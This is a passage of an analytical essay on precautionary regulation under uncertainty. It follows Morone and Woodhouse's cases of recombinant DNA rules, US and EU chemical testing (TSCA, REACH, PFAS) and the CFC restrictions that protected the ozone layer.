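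The NIH also paid for a worst-case experiment, in which investigators tried to create a dangerous organism. They put the DNA of a virus into *E. coli* and gave the altered bacteria to mice. One of the thirteen experimental combinations caused illness, at a much lower rate than the virus alone would have. The results reassured most scientists, and one biochemist argued that such work was safer than handling the virus. Several critics replied that the one positive result showed a new route to disease, which could not have existed without gene splicing.

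Both readings fit the result because they concern different questions. A regulator deciding how much containment to require can reasonably compare the altered bacteria with the virus, since laboratories already handled viruses under known precautions. But the experiment also tested whether splicing could create a new route of infection, and critics could point to a positive result on that question.

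A related series of hamster experiments ended in a similar disagreement. The animals developed no tumors under normal experimental conditions, but they did under less likely conditions that an accident might produce. The researchers and most of their colleagues took this as evidence that the work was safe, while a small minority objected to the methods and the interpretation.

Other evidence came from calculation and basic biology. Analysts imagined that bacteria engineered to make insulin had escaped, replaced all the normal *E. coli* in a person's gut and produced as much insulin as they could. They calculated that even then the insulin would have little if any effect. Biologists also learned that plant and animal genes seldom work in bacteria unless someone deliberately alters them to do so, which made it less likely that a scientist would create a dangerous organism by accident.

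### How the rules came down

The NIH's first major revision of the guidelines, issued in December 1978, assigned most experiments to lower levels of containment and exempted the least hazardous classes. It also reduced biological containment for K-12 experiments to the lowest level. In 1981 the NIH exempted most K-12 experiments from the guidelines, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any class of experiment. That year it considered abolishing the guidelines but decided to keep them.

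The 1978 revision also created a standing procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose a change. The NIH published each proposal at least thirty days before its advisory committee met to discuss it in public and vote, and a federal official then published a decision. Talbot counts a revision about every three months between 1978 and 1982. Small, frequent changes made mistakes easier to reverse, although nearly all the changes loosened the rules.

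The evidence supported some steps better than others. The feeding and monitoring studies had tested K-12, but the NIH also approved other hosts and relaxed the rules for most experiments that did not use K-12. The signatories of the 1974 letter had asked for a program of risk experiments, but the NIH did not publish its first formal plan for assessing the risks until 1979, after the largest relaxation. Morone and Woodhouse grant that the NIH could have tested more thoroughly, kept the burden of proof on the researchers for longer and relaxed the guidelines more slowly.

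They still consider this the closest of their cases to a complete system, largely because of the nature of the hazard. Scientists could contain an accident with altered bacteria, so they could keep working while they learned. Unlike reactor engineers, they could also test their worst fears directly.

Testing changed the rules and also shifted the burden of proof from the researchers to their critics. Once the studies had shown that K-12 was unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, people who still claimed that the risks were high had to produce evidence of their own. A conservative start allows for this shift when the evidence is good enough, but nobody had defined "good enough" beforehand, so the scientific community decided by consensus.

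### The charge that scientists closed ranks

Critics distrusted that consensus. Scientists had voiced their doubts freely in 1974, when they expected to write the rules themselves. By 1977 Congress was considering a national commission with the power to license laboratories and fine violators. Prominent scientists, including some who had first urged caution, were now telling Congress that the early fears had been greatly overstated. The critics concluded that researchers had hidden their differences to escape outside control. Some researchers also hoped to make money from the new biotechnology industry. And the NIH regulated the research it funded, so scientists who wanted grants had reason not to offend it.

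Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest probably played some part, but they don't think it can explain the whole outcome, because scientists can also build careers by challenging accepted views with solid research. They add that experts argued fiercely about reactor safety even though the Atomic Energy Commission both funded and regulated nuclear power. They argue that the strategy suited the problem even if the critics were right about bias.

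The comparison with nuclear power answers only part of the charge, by showing that a funding agency with a conflict of interest cannot always silence dissent. But the biologists were judging rules for their own work, while physicists could criticize reactors without inviting restrictions on their own laboratories, because rules on reactors mainly restricted an industry.

Better evidence against the charge comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted the higher-containment research at Harvard and MIT for six months in 1976 and appointed a board of residents to study it. The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than seventy-five hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines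 with a few added restrictions. They relied on experts for facts, but they had no grants to protect. However, they were endorsing the strict rules of 1976, so their verdict is weak evidence about the later relaxations.

Outsiders had less influence at the national level. According to the National Academies, the discussion at Asilomar stayed on scientific issues, although people were already asking whether scientists or the public should decide. The NIH committee began with fourteen members, all scientists. It added two lay members in 1976 and grew to twenty-five members in 1978, including at least six with expertise in law, public attitudes, the environment or similar subjects. By then, Morone and Woodhouse note, the controversy was fading.

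The safety record supports the scientists. By 1983, according to Talbot, laboratories had produced millions of altered bacterial clones without any demonstrated hazard. Talbot was an NIH official, but Morone and Woodhouse also knew of no health problems from the research. But if the danger was never real, a careless relaxation would have produced the same record as a careful one. The NIH could have answered its critics more convincingly by publishing in advance a standard for relaxing the rules and letting people outside the field judge whether the results met it.

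### Later uses of the approach

The guidelines still exist, but the NIH no longer reviews experiments as it once did. Third World Network (2020), an advocacy group, complains that the advisory committee's successor gives general advice on biomedical technologies and does not check the safety of particular experiments. Local committees at research institutions are now almost always the only reviewers, and a member who thinks an experiment is too risky has nowhere to appeal.

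Other scientists have borrowed the idea of revisable rules. A National Academies committee, proposing oversight for research that people might misuse, cited the guidelines as a model because they could be revised in light of experience. It also warned that identifying worrying experiments would not stop a determined person from doing harm. Gregory Kaebnick of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, has defended a similar approach to gene drives, which can spread a chosen gene through a wild population. He and his co-authors opposed halting all such research until strict global oversight existed. The Hastings Center's *Off Ramps Rather than Barricades* explains that they preferred targeted checks on the way to a possible release, with chances to stop.

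In December 2024, 38 scientists went further in the Science article "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life". Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and the scientists feared that immune systems might fail to recognize them. They argued that nobody should create such organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked funders not to support attempts. Scientists and others also discussed mirror life at Asilomar in February 2025, when they met to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary.

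Like the signatories of the 1974 letter, these scientists assumed the worst and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to proceed. But in 1974 either better knowledge or better containment could have ended the deferral, whereas the 2024 group said that even built-in biological containment would not justify making mirror bacteria. Researchers in the 1970s could also feed K-12 to volunteers and see whether it survived. A comparable test on mirror bacteria would require making them first, so any case for lifting the restriction would have to rest on indirect evidence.

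## Testing the likeliest dangers first: industrial chemicals

Biologists testing the risks of gene splicing could concentrate on one bacterial strain because most laboratories used it. Regulators of industrial chemicals could not narrow their testing this way. Before 1976 the United States did not even have a list of the chemicals its companies made and used, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. The inventory the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later compiled held more than fifty thousand. A standard animal test for cancer takes about two years of dosing, then months of examining tissue, so no agency could test everything on the list.

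Regulators also could not wait for harm to appear, because that can take decades. Prioritized testing is a compromise in which an agency uses its limited testing capacity first on chemicals with both high exposure and high probable harm. But the agency doesn't know how toxic each chemical is before testing it, and often nobody has counted the people exposed. It therefore has to rank chemicals by guesswork, and the strategy is useful only if rough guesses are good enough.

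### Testing every pesticide

Congress avoided having to decide which pesticides to test first by requiring tests of all of them. Under laws of 1906 and 1910, federal agencies could seize a dangerous product only after it had gone on sale, and then had to prove in court that it exceeded legal limits. A 1938 law required manufacturers to test drugs before selling them, and the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act extended the requirement to pesticides in 1947. Manufacturers then had to register any pesticide sold across state lines and submit toxicity test results.

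The 1947 act required manufacturers to register their products with the Department of Agriculture, which handled registration until the new EPA took over in 1970. Morone and Woodhouse mistakenly name the Food and Drug Administration instead, which obscures a conflict of interest. The Department of Agriculture also worked to raise farm output, much as the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it regulated.

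A 1972 law strengthened the system. It let EPA refuse to register a pesticide unless the evidence clearly showed that its benefits outweighed its risks, and let the agency restrict the more dangerous products to certified users. It also compensated manufacturers whose products EPA ordered off the market, which gave them less reason to fight a ban.

Testing every pesticide was feasible because manufacturers used only about six hundred chemicals in them in the 1980s, and fewer than two hundred of those predominated. But many older products had been registered on the basis of studies that later toxicologists considered inadequate. Congress told EPA in 1972 to review the old registrations, but the work went slowly. In 1988 Congress set deadlines and fees for reviewing pesticides first registered before November 1984. A 1996 law made the review permanent, with each pesticide due for review about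 every fifteen years.

Some of the old studies were fraudulent. In 1976 federal inspectors began to uncover fabricated data at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories in Illinois, then one of the country's largest toxicology testing firms. American and Canadian regulators audited its pesticide studies and found most of them invalid, and in 1983 a federal jury convicted three of the company's former officials. The scandal led to rules on "good laboratory practice", which require a laboratory to keep its raw data, appoint a quality-assurance unit separate from the study's scientists, and admit government inspectors. The rules made fraud easier to detect, but manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratories that test their products.

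A recent Supreme Court ruling has also made registration more important. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Court blocked claims that Monsanto had failed to warn people about glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, according to National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026). Plaintiffs can still sue on other grounds, such as defective design, but they have lost one way to bring out evidence that EPA's reviewers may have missed.

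### Screening new chemicals

Industrial chemicals were too numerous for this treatment. By the early 1970s, about a thousand new ones were entering the American market each year. An EPA official told Congress that 10 to 20 percent of them posed environmental threats, which would have meant up to two hundred new hazards a year.

In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) so that EPA could stop dangerous chemicals before anyone depended on them. A Senate committee cited vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastic. Industries connected with it already accounted for 1 percent of the national product, and the committee observed that regulators could have acted far more easily before those industries grew so large.

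At least ninety days before starting commercial production, a manufacturer had to send EPA a premanufacture notice. It described the chemical's structure, expected volume, uses, by-products and disposal, along with any test results. The agency's scientists then reviewed it in stages:

1. One team gave the chemical a toxicity rating, based on how substances with similar structures behave.
2. Another group rated how heavily people and the environment were likely to be exposed.
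3. If exposure was not high and every health and ecological concern was low, the chemical passed.
4. Otherwise it went through as many as three more levels of review, in which more senior officials examined it more closely.

This approach reserved the closest review for a minority of chemicals. EPA had to be selective because the number of notices from companies rose from 38 in 1979 to 1,248 in 1984. Its professional staff of about 125 could spend only a little more than one person-month on each notice. Much of that effort was wasted, since companies filed notices early in development and eventually produced only about three of every ten chemicals. EPA later exempted several classes from full review, including chemicals made in small volumes and polymers with very large molecules, which scientists considered relatively nontoxic.

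Companies had filed nearly 4,700 notices by the end of 1984. By early 1985 EPA had rejected fewer than 0.4 percent of the chemicals outright, or fewer than twenty. If even 10 percent of the chemicals had been dangerous, that would have been more than 460.

Morone and Woodhouse offer three explanations for the gap. Manufacturers may have held back their riskier chemicals because they expected EPA to refuse them. The early estimates of danger may have been too high. Or the screening may have let hazardous chemicals through.

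EPA certainly deterred companies from making some new chemicals. In 1980 one company gave up six new plasticizers, which make plastics flexible, after EPA delayed production and demanded more data. In 1982 manufacturers withdrew sixteen notices, and EPA would probably have acted against some of those chemicals. But these numbers are too small to explain the whole gap, unless companies also abandoned many more chemicals before telling EPA about them.

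Later evidence makes it more likely that the screening missed some dangers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2005), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported that companies did not have to test a new chemical before submitting it unless EPA had issued a rule requiring tests, and that they generally did not test voluntarily. This contradicts Morone and Woodhouse's belief that the act made manufacturers demonstrate the safety of new chemicals. EPA predicted toxicity with models that compared the chemical with similar molecules, and GAO concluded that the reviews gave only limited assurance of catching risks before a chemical went on sale.

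Outsiders could not easily judge which explanation was right. Manufacturers claimed trade secrecy for at least one item in about half of the notices, and for everything in some. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* adds that EPA did not routinely challenge such claims, so nobody knew how many were justified. Secrecy also weakened the feedback the system depended on, because a scientist who observed harm might not know what chemical people had been exposed to. A notice also contained only the manufacturer's forecast of how customers would use the product. EPA could require another notice for a significant new use, but it first had to anticipate or discover that use.

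### Ranking the chemicals already in use

Premanufacture notices did nothing about the tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market. For these, Congress created the Interagency Testing Committee, made up of representatives from fourteen federal agencies and programs. The committee recommends chemicals for priority testing on the basis of:

- how much of the chemical companies produce;
- how much of it is likely to enter the environment;
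- how many people will be exposed;
- how closely its structure resembles that of known dangerous chemicals.

The act limited the committee's list to fifty entries at a time, so the committee had to set priorities. It also gave EPA one year to respond to each recommendation, a deadline meant to keep the agency from ignoring them.

The committee began with a computer search of the scientific literature on toxicity, which produced several thousand candidates. Its staff scored them and examined the highest-scoring ones in detail. Each year the members compared dossiers of ten to fifty pages on about sixty chemicals. By 1986 the committee had considered nearly 4,000 chemicals, reviewed about 500 in detail, and recommended more than a hundred chemicals or classes of chemicals for testing. It did this with about eighteen professional staff and a budget of about $400,000, and all its members had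 other jobs.

At first the committee tried to save time by recommending whole classes of chemicals. This failed when EPA examined benzidine-based dyes and found about five hundred of them, sold under 25,000 trade names. They differed too much in structure, volume and likely exposure for one set of tests to represent them all. After similar trouble with another class, the committee mostly recommended chemicals one at a time.

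Exposure was harder to estimate. The only nearly comprehensive data came from a 1972 survey of five thousand workplaces, which often measured exposure indirectly. For example, many degreasing solvents contained chlorobenzene, so analysts assumed that everyone at a workplace that used such solvents had been exposed to it. EPA later believed this method had exaggerated some exposures by up to 1,000 percent. The survey also ignored exposure outside work.

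Suppose an agency ranks three chemicals, one of them a solvent, by multiplying the rate of illness among exposed people by the number exposed. If it overestimates the number of people exposed to the solvent by a factor of ten, the solvent's score will be ten times too high.

| Invented chemical | Illnesses per 10,000 people exposed | People exposed, first estimate | Expected illnesses | People exposed, corrected | Expected illnesses, corrected |
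|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent | 3 | 400,000 | 120 | 40,000 | 12 |
| Dye | 8 | 100,000 | 80 | 100,000 | 80 |
| Resin | 5 | 60,000 | 30 | 60,000 | 30 |

The solvent falls from first place to last. If the agency could test only one chemical and relied on the original ranking, it would test the least urgent of the three.

The order changes because the error affected only the solvent. If the survey had exaggerated all three exposures tenfold, the totals would have been wrong but the ranking would still have been right. When errors are uneven, the agency can rely on the order of two chemicals only if their scores differ by more than the possible error. The example also assumes that the agency knows the illness rates. If its estimates of those rates could also be wrong by a factor of ten, a score could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

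The committee's crude estimates were therefore probably good enough to shorten the list of chemicals in the early stages of its work, but not to decide later which of the remaining chemicals should come first. Setting aside a barely toxic chemical that never leaves the factory is fairly safe, because its score would stay low even after a large correction. Choosing among sixty chemicals that have all scored high is much less reliable.

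### From ranking to restriction

A good ranking helped little unless EPA acted on it. By mid-1980 the agency had answered only four of the thirty-three recommendations whose one-year deadline had passed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. EPA caught up by late 1983, partly by negotiating tests with companies, which it considered quicker than ordering the tests.

Morone and Woodhouse thought that if these agreements kept working, about half of the committee's recommendations would lead to earlier or more thorough testing. But GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) found that in the act's first fifteen years, EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals and had assessed the results for 13.

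The law was part of the difficulty. EPA's *Data Development (Testing)* explains that the agency could require tests only after finding that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made enough of it that substantial exposure might result. An agency without data on toxicity or exposure would struggle to make either finding. EPA also had to issue a formal rule each time, and it turned increasingly to voluntary programs, as GAO (2007) recounts. Those programs depended on the industry's consent. According to GAO (2006), there were more than 200 chemicals produced in large volumes for which the industry had not agreed to provide test data.

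Asbestos showed that even abundant data might not be enough. It was a known human carcinogen, and in 1989 EPA issued a rule to phase out most of its uses. Environmental Law Reporter's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) describes this as the agency's first use of the act to ban a dangerous substance. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in 1991 because it lacked the "substantial evidence" the law required (GAO, 2009). At the time, the act required EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection, and the court held that EPA had not properly considered measures short of a ban. After the ruling, EPA could still ban asbestos products that companies had already stopped making (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992).

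EPA officials told GAO that the legal standard for proving unreasonable risk had generally discouraged them from trying to ban or limit existing chemicals. By 2016 the agency had required tests of only about 200 chemicals. GAO's reports count five existing chemicals or chemical groups that EPA had restricted. But *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* (2026) counts only one final and enforceable rule in forty years, on PCBs, which manufacturers used in electrical equipment. GAO's total is higher because it includes every restriction EPA issued, even the asbestos rule that did not stay in force.

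### The 2016 reform and its backlog

Congress rewrote much of the act in 2016. EPA could now order tests without issuing a rule, and no longer had to show that a restriction was the least burdensome one. It had to ignore the cost of regulation when deciding whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable, but still considered costs when choosing a remedy. Congress also set deadlines for evaluating existing chemicals, beginning with ten, and required a formal finding on each new chemical before production could start (GAO, 2023).

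That last change nearly reversed the results of screening. In the first half of 2026, EPA found only thirteen new substances or uses "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). In every other completed review, it found that the substance or use might present such a risk, which obliges the agency to issue an order. These orders usually allow production under restrictions, so they are not comparable with the rejections of the 1980s. But in the 1980s a company could generally proceed if EPA took no action within the review period, so the low rejection rate may have been due as much to that rule as to the chemicals' safety.

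The extra work has taken time. EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions on new chemicals in June 2026, and its reviews still overran the ninety-day limit. A court-approved agreement committed it to finish eleven evaluations of existing chemicals that year, but it had finished one by midyear. EPA has also been slow to issue rules after finishing evaluations. It completed its evaluation of the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020, and the law gave it two years to issue a final rule. Six years after the evaluation, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond still listed the rule as unfinished.

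EPA has also been slow to collect data that already exist. In December 2024 it told manufacturers of sixteen chemicals to submit unpublished health and safety studies by March 2025. Mondaq's *EPA Extends TSCA Reporting Submission Deadline For 16 Substances* (2025) describes two postponements, and a third has moved the deadline to May 2027. The agency has issued no test order since October 2024, and Beveridge & Diamond expect none until those studies arrive.

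The Interagency Testing Committee has lost much of its influence over which chemicals are tested first. EPA's *Interagency Testing Committee (ITC) Reports* records that the committee left its list unchanged at meetings in December 2019 and April 2020. It later added 24 flame retardants and 15 substances that EPA had already designated as high priority, according to EPA's *Seventy-Fourth Report of the TSCA Interagency Testing Committee* (2021). National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that EPA's inspector general is examining how current the committee keeps its list and whether anyone deals with the chemicals on it.

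The reformed system suffered a serious defeat on September 15, 2026, when the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) compares the possible effects with those of the asbestos decision. In 2020 EPA had examined 53 uses of the solvent and found unreasonable risks in 47. In 2022 it replaced those findings with a single judgment on the chemical as a whole. The 2024 rule based on that judgment would have phased out all but 13 uses. The court held that EPA must judge each use separately and consider protective equipment if the evidence shows that workers wear it. It also objected that EPA had treated almost any risk as unreasonable.

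The decision makes evaluations more precise, since the same solvent may endanger someone stripping a bathtub but not a worker wearing a respirator. It also adds work for an agency that is already behind schedule. EPA had proposed similar changes in September 2025, and Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reports that the agency sent a final version to the White House on November 4, 2026. It was still under review there later that month.

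Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick (2026) point out in *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* that the proposal would let EPA leave out uses and exposures unlikely to create an unreasonable risk. This would prioritize testing among a single chemical's uses and exposures, and it could save a good deal of time. But EPA would have to decide which exposures were negligible before evaluating them, and its exposure estimates have been a weak point since the 1970s.

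### No data, no market

Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, in force since 2007, a company may not make or import a metric ton or more of most substances in a year until it has registered safety data on them. A company that delays its tests therefore loses sales. REACH applies to old chemicals as well as new ones, whereas under TSCA, as GAO explained in 2007, companies had to develop data on an existing chemical only if EPA issued a rule. American companies could keep selling an untested chemical while EPA gathered grounds for requiring tests.

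European lawmakers still had to decide which of the old chemicals to cover first, and they ranked them mainly by the weight produced. Companies had until 2010 to register the chemicals made in the largest quantities, until 2013 for the middle group, and until 2018 for the rest. Chemicals made in larger quantities also require more tests. Ranking by weight avoids much of the circularity in the American system, because a manufacturer knows how many tons of a chemical it makes before anyone has tested it.

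However, weight is only a rough guide to danger. A thousand tons of a chemical that never leaves a sealed plant may harm fewer people than ten tons in a household spray. The law partly allowed for this by giving known carcinogens the earliest deadline, even in small quantities. Registration also does not guarantee good data. Companies can often infer a chemical's effects from tests on similar ones, and European regulators have found many files incomplete. REACH gives companies a reason to produce data promptly, but officials still have to check the data and decide what to restrict.

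### PFAS

PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorine-based chemicals, are hard for both systems to handle. Manufacturers use them in nonstick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam because they resist heat, water and grease. Many of them, or the substances they turn into, hardly break down in nature, and some are toxic to people.

Testing PFAS one by one, starting with the worst, would take far too long, and the chemicals would accumulate in the meantime. Ranking chemicals by present exposure also understates the danger of those that persist, because each year's emissions add to what is already in soil and water. PFAS could instead be treated as a class, although they differ in toxicity and use, as the benzidine dyes did.

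In 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed that the European Union restrict nearly the whole PFAS family, with exemptions for uses that are difficult to replace. Their case rests largely on persistence, which the family shares, so officials would not have to prove that each chemical is toxic. The drawback is that the restriction would probably cover some harmless chemicals too.

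A rule the US EPA issued in October 2023 requires anyone who has manufactured PFAS since 2011 to report volumes, uses, exposures and known health effects. Reporting was due to begin in November 2024, but EPA has since moved the start to January 31, 2027, at the latest, according to National Law Review's *EPA Again Delays TSCA PFAS Reporting Deadlines* (2026). EPA has also proposed exemptions, including one for mixtures that contain very little PFAS. These would reduce companies' paperwork, but might lose the information EPA would need to rank the chemicals by exposure.

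EPA also tried to use its powers over significant new uses to stop one source of PFAS. The company Inhance treated plastics with fluorine, using a process that had not changed since 1983 and turned out to create some PFAS. Mondaq's *EPA Exceeds Statutory Authority In PFAS Fluorination Case* (2024) explains that EPA ordered the company in December 2023 to change the process or stop. The Fifth Circuit threw out the orders the following March because a forty-year-old process could not be a "new" use. To restrict the process under TSCA, EPA would have to use the slower procedure for existing chemicals and weigh the costs, even though it had learned of the problem only recently.

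## Acting early and tightening in steps: ozone-depleting chemicals

A toxicity test, the main tool for screening industrial chemicals, would not have revealed the danger of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s and in spray cans from the Second World War onward. CFCs are nontoxic and nonflammable, and they react with almost nothing. This stability lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that holds most of the world's ozone. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and harm crops.

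Nobody can contain a gas that has mixed into the atmosphere, or test its effects at full scale without exposing everyone. Regulators can still act early and tighten in steps, starting with the cheapest step that would reduce the danger substantially and using the time it gains to find out whether they need more expensive ones. This strategy depends on having a cheap first step that addresses a large share of the problem, and on someone being ready to take the second. For climate change, the other atmospheric threat in *Averting Catastrophe*, no country had taken even a first step when the book appeared.

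### The supersonic transport

The first warning about ozone concerned the supersonic transport (SST), an aircraft that Boeing hoped to build. Around 1970, rough worst-case calculations by a Boeing scientist, Halstead Harrison, suggested that water vapor from the exhaust might deplete ozone. A congressman who opposed the project obtained the report and publicized it. Harrison then disavowed his first figures and estimated that a full fleet would deplete ozone by only 3.8 percent. A study group sponsored by MIT also judged that the effect should be insignificant.

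Both had concentrated on water vapor in the exhaust. In early 1971 the atmospheric chemist Harold Johnston calculated that nitrogen oxides were a much greater threat. By his figures, five hundred SSTs flying seven hours a day could destroy up to half of the ozone layer.

Congress refused to go ahead with the aircraft that year. Morone and Woodhouse later call this a ban and count it as a precaution against ozone loss, but they also report that the project's cost and sonic booms weighed heavily in the decision. The precaution was easy to take because nobody yet owned or depended on an SST.

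### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs were already in use all over the world when two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, identified the danger in late 1973. They published their theory in June 1974. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, proposed that chlorine from CFCs acts as a catalyst, which destroys ozone without being used up. The theory has five steps:

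1. Winds carry CFCs up to the stratosphere, which can take as long as ten years.
2. Ultraviolet light there breaks the molecules apart and releases chlorine atoms. Shorter wavelengths carry more energy, as Rowland explained in his Nobel lecture, and almost any molecule will break up if the wavelength is short enough.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
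4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine can now attack another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of them in this way.
5. With less ozone above, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground. The two chemists estimated that each 1 percent loss of ozone would raise skin cancer by 2 percent.

Scientists could not check the theory simply by measuring ozone, because the amount overhead varies by as much as 25 percent from day to day, and also with the season and the place. Most thought they could not tell a loss caused by people from natural variation until it reached about 5 percent. By then the atmosphere would hold enough CFCs to go on destroying ozone for decades.

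They tested the steps separately instead. By late 1975, Arthur Schmeltekopf, a physicist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), had reported that measurements from weather balloons showed CFCs in the stratosphere in the predicted amounts. The concentrations began to fall above about nine miles, and only traces remained at the highest levels sampled, so something was destroying the CFCs at the predicted rate. Other researchers shone ultraviolet lamps on CFCs in laboratories and found that each molecule released one or two chlorine atoms. Within about a year, even the industry conceded these first steps.

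The reaction between chlorine and ozone was harder to observe in the atmosphere. Scientists reasoned that some of the released chlorine should form hydrochloric acid, which would be easier to detect than a small loss of ozone. Researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used balloons and U-2 aircraft to measure the acid and found more of it in the upper atmosphere than lower down, so it was forming there and not rising from the ground.

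These tests persuaded most scientists that the theory was basically right. The tests showed that each process was real, but they could not show how much ozone the world would lose, because that depended on everything else happening in the stratosphere and on future CFC production.

### The aerosol ban

The industry wanted proof before any regulation. American companies sold $400 million to $450 million worth of CFCs a year, and the American Chemical Society complained that a restriction would be "the first regulation to be based entirely on an unverified scientific prediction". In 1975 a federal task force instead advised the government to ban CFCs in new refrigerators and air conditioners unless new evidence contradicted the theory, and it assumed that CFC aerosols would be banned. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences accepted the theory but advised the government to postpone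 regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

Congress chose a standard of proof that allowed early action. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act let EPA restrict CFC aerosols if they could "reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health or welfare. In March 1978 EPA and two other agencies banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans. They exempted a few uses, including some medicines, that had no satisfactory substitutes.

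The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which joined in the ban, estimated that it would affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol containers Americans bought each year. Propellants had accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption in the mid-1970s, and regulators later credited the ban with removing nearly half of the country's total. Consumers and manufacturers deserve some of that credit, because CFC releases from aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million by 1977, before the ban, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). The ban was also cheap, because companies could switch to other propellants or to hand pumps.

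The EPA considered banning CFC refrigerants but dropped the idea, partly because manufacturers argued that no economical substitute existed. Older refrigerants, such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, were also more dangerous in a kitchen. Exempting refrigeration was reasonable if the agency meant to revisit the decision.

In 1980 EPA did propose a ceiling on total American production of CFCs. Manufacturers would have bid at auction for the right to produce fixed quantities, and higher prices would have encouraged users to adopt substitutes where they easily could, so EPA would not have had to judge which uses were essential. The proposal drew about two thousand formal complaints, many from an alliance of some five hundred corporations. In March 1982 EPA announced that it would soon propose holding production at its 1981 level, but it never did.

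The first step therefore gained time, but nobody used it to prepare a second. Sweden and Canada had banned CFC aerosols by 1980, and Denmark and Norway soon followed, but most European countries did not. Western Europe stopped building new CFC plants, but this had no effect on emissions because existing plants had spare capacity. Morone and Woodhouse report that by the mid-1980s the world was releasing as much ozone-depleting material as it had at the height of the controversy.

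### Falling forecasts and the Antarctic hole

Meanwhile the forecasts had become more reassuring. The National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, revised its estimate of the eventual loss several times. Morone and Woodhouse report these figures:

| Date and source | Forecast loss of ozone | Assumptions and new findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, National Research Council | 16.5% | Production continues at current rates; the loss would be at least 30% if production grew 7% a year until 2000 |
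| 1982, National Research Council | 6–12% | Scientists had found unexpected sources of ozone, and expected the greenhouse effect to cool the stratosphere and slow the destruction |
| 1983, National Research Council | 2–4%, or possibly a gain of 1% | Newer information about the chemistry |
| 1984–85, Harvard researchers | About 15% | Use keeps growing, and losses accelerate once the gases reach a certain concentration |

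The last figure is not directly comparable with the one before it, because part of the rise came from new chemistry and part from assuming that companies would make more CFCs. Even in its reassuring report, the council acknowledged that ozone might fall by 10 percent by 2040 in some circumstances, but the council and the press emphasized the lower figure. Morone and Woodhouse fault the council for not giving separate forecasts for low, medium and high growth in CFC production. With these, policy makers could have checked whether production was staying within the range they had accepted.

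A regulator who followed these forecasts closely would have made a serious mistake. Suppose she tolerated a 5 percent loss of ozone and assumed that the loss is proportional to production. In 1979 she would have cut production by about 70 percent from the level the forecast assumed. In 1982, using the middle of the forecast range, she would have required a cut of only 44 percent. In 1983 she would have let production rise by two-thirds and might well have repealed the aerosol ban.

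In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. The loss came each October, in the Antarctic spring, and no model had predicted it. The models included reactions among gases but left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that form in the extreme cold of polar winter. On those surfaces, chlorine changes from harmless compounds into forms that attack ozone when sunlight returns.

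The ozone hole did not strictly refute the forecasts, which were of the eventual average ozone loss over the whole world, but it showed that they were no guide to the worst that could happen. By the early 1980s the models described about two hundred reactions, more than twice as many as in 1974, and scientists knew many of the reaction rates much better. These improvements gave people good reason to trust the models on the processes they covered, but did not show what the models left out. Biologists had at least fed the bacteria to volunteers when they relaxed the rules on gene splicing, whereas nobody had made a comparable test of the atmosphere.

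Too strict a limit on CFCs would also have been easier to reverse than too loose a one. Companies could start making CFCs again if the danger turned out to be small, but if it turned out to be large, the extra CFCs released under a looser limit would stay in the air for up to a century. A lower forecast of harm is therefore a weaker reason to loosen a rule than a higher forecast is to tighten it.

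Morone and Woodhouse were also partly reassured, concluding that the damage might be somewhat less than scientists had first expected. Their chapter on ozone does not mention the Antarctic hole. But they saw the danger of delay, and suggested that even greater caution might have been warranted because CFCs last so long.

### A treaty built for revision

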